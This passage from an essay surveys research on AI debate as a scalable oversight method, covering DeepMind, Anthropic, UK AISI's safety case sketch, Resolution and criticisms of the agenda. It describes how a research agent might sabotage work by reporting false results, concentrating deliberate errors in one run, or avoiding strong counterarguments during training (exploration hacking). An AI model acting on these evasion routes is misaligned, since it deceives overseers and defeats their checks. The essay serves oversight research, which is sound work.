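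Shah and Irpan's group at DeepMind described obfuscated arguments as an open problem and accepted that debate will fail if an honest debater has no efficient answer to arguments made in bad faith. The group could continue partly because it had a more modest target than Christiano's worst-case standard. A counterexample about an arbitrarily capable system defeats Christiano's goal but is almost irrelevant to DeepMind's, because DeepMind planned only for the next few increases in scale and assumed that capabilities would not jump suddenly without a jump in computing power or research effort. It wanted methods that developers could quickly add to existing training, because it thought powerful AI might arrive by 2030. It also proposed monitoring and access controls in case the training failed.

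In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar reported that most of the oversight team's effort was going into experiments on various forms of debate, which it had not yet published. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), DeepMind researchers acknowledged the earlier negative results and tested simpler ways to help people check facts in AI output. Showing people evidence found by an AI helped a lot, but also showing them the AI's reasoning and confidence could lead them to trust it too much.

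### Anthropic's unclear position

It is unclear whether the Anthropic debate work that produced the 2023 experiments continued after 2024. None of the accounts by DeepMind, UK AISI or Irving mentions debate experiments at Anthropic after that year. This is weak evidence that the work stopped, since outsiders know about DeepMind's recent experiments only because the team mentioned them.

Irving told 80,000 Hours that, at a rough guess, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind all rely on the same mixture: training a good character into the model, having models help to supervise models, and watching them closely. Using models to help supervise models is scalable oversight in a broad sense, but it doesn't have to involve debate. It is therefore unclear from this record whether Anthropic stayed with debate or left it.

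### The safety case sketch

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues, all then at UK AISI, outlined one for a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. Each of its tasks would take a person 5 to 15 days. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a datacentre with no outside connection, and sends back a paper. The developers then reset the datacentre, hold several debates about the paper, and use it only if it passes every one.

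The case rests on four claims:

| Claim | What could make it false | Support available in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to the game's equilibrium | The models avoid certain strong arguments during training, so that training never reinforces them | Early ideas, but no known way to rule this out |
| Near that equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases | Obfuscated arguments, unstable arguments or systematic human error | A new protocol against obfuscation; nothing yet on stability |
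| The share of wrong answers stays low once the agent is in use | New tasks differ from those in training | Developers keep training the agent on debates about its work |
| Errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome | The agent coordinates its errors | Isolation, resets and an analysis of possible attacks |

The failure in the first row is exploration hacking. For instance, Bob might never try a good counterargument that he doesn't want people to learn about. Buhl and colleagues called the lack of a defence against this a major gap.

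Invented numbers can illustrate the fourth claim. Suppose sabotage takes at least ten bad actions, and the agent takes 1,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1%, which averages one error per run. If the errors are unrelated, the agent makes ten or more in about one of every ten million runs. But the same rate allows 100 errors over 100 runs, and a scheming agent could make them all in one run. The error limit therefore has to hold within each run. Buhl and colleagues rely on frequent retraining for this, which works only if the debates catch the bad actions.

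They also pointed out a loophole in prover-estimator debate. Alice can change a word's meaning from one subclaim to the next, and a judge who sees only the last subclaim won't notice. Cross-examination, the remedy proposed in 2019 for such tricks, is not part of the newer protocol. Buhl and colleagues hoped someone could combine the two.

The case applies only where a few errors do little harm, and its authors doubted that this would be true of the most dangerous superhuman systems. They hoped that earlier systems, under careful conditions, could do the alignment research needed for later ones. They thought better theory would help people evaluate the solutions those earlier systems proposed.

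*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for borrowing a term from safety engineering without the practice behind it. Engineers in safety-critical industries use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas AI researchers have tended to use one to justify a finished system. The criticism is only partly fair to Buhl and colleagues, whose case covers training and continued use. But they do start with the conclusion a developer would want to defend, then look for the evidence it would need.

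### Grants and a new organisation

The sketch became the basis for the alignment section of UK AISI's research agenda, published in May 2025. Buhl and colleagues had turned the gaps in their argument into a list of research problems, which an institute can offer to outside researchers. UK AISI does this on a large scale through its grant programme, the Alignment Project. In February 2026 it announced the first 60 projects and gave the total funding as £27 million. Resolution's founders, some of whom came from the team that ran the programme, give the total as £30 million, and neither figure shows how much went to debate.

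Resolution began under the name Sequent. Its founders came from UK AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a research group that uses mathematics to study how networks learn. They want 40 to 80 staff within two years and hope to raise an initial $100–150 million. Debate is part of only one of the five areas of interest they list. They wrote that debate "is useless" if practical training can't reach its safe equilibria. They expect research on how networks learn to help show which equilibria training can reach.

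The founders considered joining a laboratory instead, which would have given them easier access to the best models. They stayed independent partly because they might find only obstacles to alignment, and they thought it would be easier to say so loudly from outside a laboratory.

### Distrust of generalisation

Irving's doubts about the main alternative to scalable oversight go back to an argument with Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the original papers on debate and amplification and now runs Anthropic. Irving told 80,000 Hours that they sketched their views on blackboards at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. By his account, the only one available, Amodei expected a model trained on plenty of good behaviour to keep behaving well as developers scaled it up, while Irving expected a sharp change somewhere above human level. No training data comes from beyond that point, so nobody could know in advance how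 the model would behave.

Irving gave the example of Sparrow, a DeepMind model from about 2022 that mostly answered factual questions and had learned to avoid racist remarks. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it still avoided racism in its factual answers but would write extremely racist poems. The interviewer objected that more capable models should generalise better. Irving accepted that they might, but he thought developers were relying on this too much.

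Shah and colleagues preferred debate to weak-to-strong generalisation for a similar reason. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's flawed labels, and developers adjust the training in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor. Shah and colleagues were more hopeful about improving the labels than about understanding generalisation well enough to rely on it.

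This motive is therefore documented at two organisations, but not everyone who stayed shares it. Pfau, for example, is much more optimistic about generalisation. Resolution also plans to study personas, clusters of traits that a model learns together, partly in the hope that good character will carry over to superintelligence.

### Hedging, precision and self-interest

Resolution's founders wrote that they know of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed, and they do not claim that debate probably will. Irving told 80,000 Hours that "everything here is a bank shot". On this view, a project needs only a modest chance of success to deserve money, as long as it would fail for different reasons than the other funded projects. This explains the funding better than confidence in debate would. But the same argument could justify almost any research, so there must be another reason for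 including debate.

Laboratories, institutes and funders stayed with the agenda partly because its problems are precise. Shah and colleagues noted that theorists can state them in the language of complexity theory and work on them before capable systems arrive. Irving added that computers can check proofs, which may make theory easier to automate than experiments. He also likes that complexity theorists celebrate obstacles. For example, three of their best-known results explain why certain families of methods cannot settle whether P equals NP. Researchers with that habit can treat a limit on debate, such as the lower bound Li and colleagues proved, as progress.

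Researchers may continue because they have built careers on debate, though published documents can't establish their motives. Resolution cites Irving's theoretical work on debate as a reason for theorists to join, so his reputation helps the organisation recruit. But he set that research aside to work in government, which is some evidence against a career motive.

DeepMind's team has dropped other work it had invested in. It moved most of its interpretability effort away from sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding concepts inside a network, after mainly negative results. It also stopped investing in the "science of deep learning" because other projects looked more promising. Habit alone therefore can't explain why it kept working on debate after the disappointing experiments reported in 2024. More likely, the team thought better models would fix the fault it had found, though this is only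 an inference from the record.

Laboratories also have an interest in safety methods that let them keep building. Shah and colleagues openly favoured methods that fit easily into current training, but their stated reason was that time may be short. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving attributed the narrow range of safety research at AI companies partly to "a dose of groupthink". But he told 80,000 Hours that they do hardly any theory because experiments have worked so well for them. Debate takes extra computation and has not yet shown a large benefit, so a laboratory guided by short-term interest would have more reason to drop it than to keep it. A laboratory might still find it convenient to point to a promising future method while building stronger systems, but no published document shows whether that has influenced anyone.

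### Two criticisms with different effects

Barnes's finding changed what other researchers did. Buhl and colleagues treated obfuscated arguments as the main way a protocol could fail to match the full tree of arguments. They required a proof that the protocol succeeds and thanked Barnes for her comments. DeepMind's reports of 2024, 2025 and 2026 all discuss the problem, and Li and colleagues credit her in the most recent protocol paper.

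Wentworth's and Yudkowsky's criticisms had no comparable effect. Buhl and colleagues cite neither of them in setting out their case. They do cite Barnes's forum post and several others, so the format of the criticisms doesn't explain the omission.

The researchers had heard the outside objections. Shah, the lead author of DeepMind's plan, had argued with Wentworth directly, as Christiano had with Yudkowsky. In their safety case, Buhl and colleagues raise a related worry without attributing it to either critic. They warn that people may know some truths only from long experience of examples, and that research taste may be hard to defend step by step. Shah and colleagues devote a short section of their plan to judgements that nobody can put into words. Neither group offers a protocol that deals with the difficulty.

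Barnes had worked with the inventors of debate, which may have helped her get attention for her critique. Two other cases suggest that a critic's precision mattered more than such connections. Christiano co-invented both methods, yet DeepMind cited his later work on knowledge that no argument can convey and still chose to concentrate on debate. Chen, Li and Xun were new to prover-estimator debate, but their correction changed its main theorem.

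Barnes, like Chen, Li and Xun, identified a particular step that a new rule or definition could replace. If Wentworth is right, researchers would have to give up decomposition for most problems, and the two sides have never agreed on a test that would settle his objection. Researchers who choose problems they can state exactly may make steady progress without answering it. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only a few cases.

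### Use in production

In October 2026, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield wrote in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that there is "no documented case" of frontier laboratories using such scalable oversight protocols in production. The claim is a single sentence in a review of related work, not the result of an investigation, but it fits what DeepMind has published. Shah and Farquhar wrote that their team now concentrates on getting its work into production. They described probes, which read a model's internal activity and help prevent misuse of Gemini, and monitors that watch the company's internal AI agents. They mentioned no production use of debate.

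The evidence against the claim depends on what counts as scalable oversight. Irving told 80,000 Hours that all the laboratories use some version of it. He believes they have trained models on the models' own critiques since OpenAI's o1, but said he could not be certain because he had not worked at a laboratory in that period. Constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, is another method of this kind. Shah and colleagues present debate as the natural extension of such critiques, in which another AI criticises the critic.

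So laboratories may already use scalable oversight, broadly defined, in production. But none of these accounts describes a production system in which two models compete for a judge's verdict, as in the 2018 proposal. Laboratories publish little about how they train their leading models, so one could be using debate without outsiders knowing.
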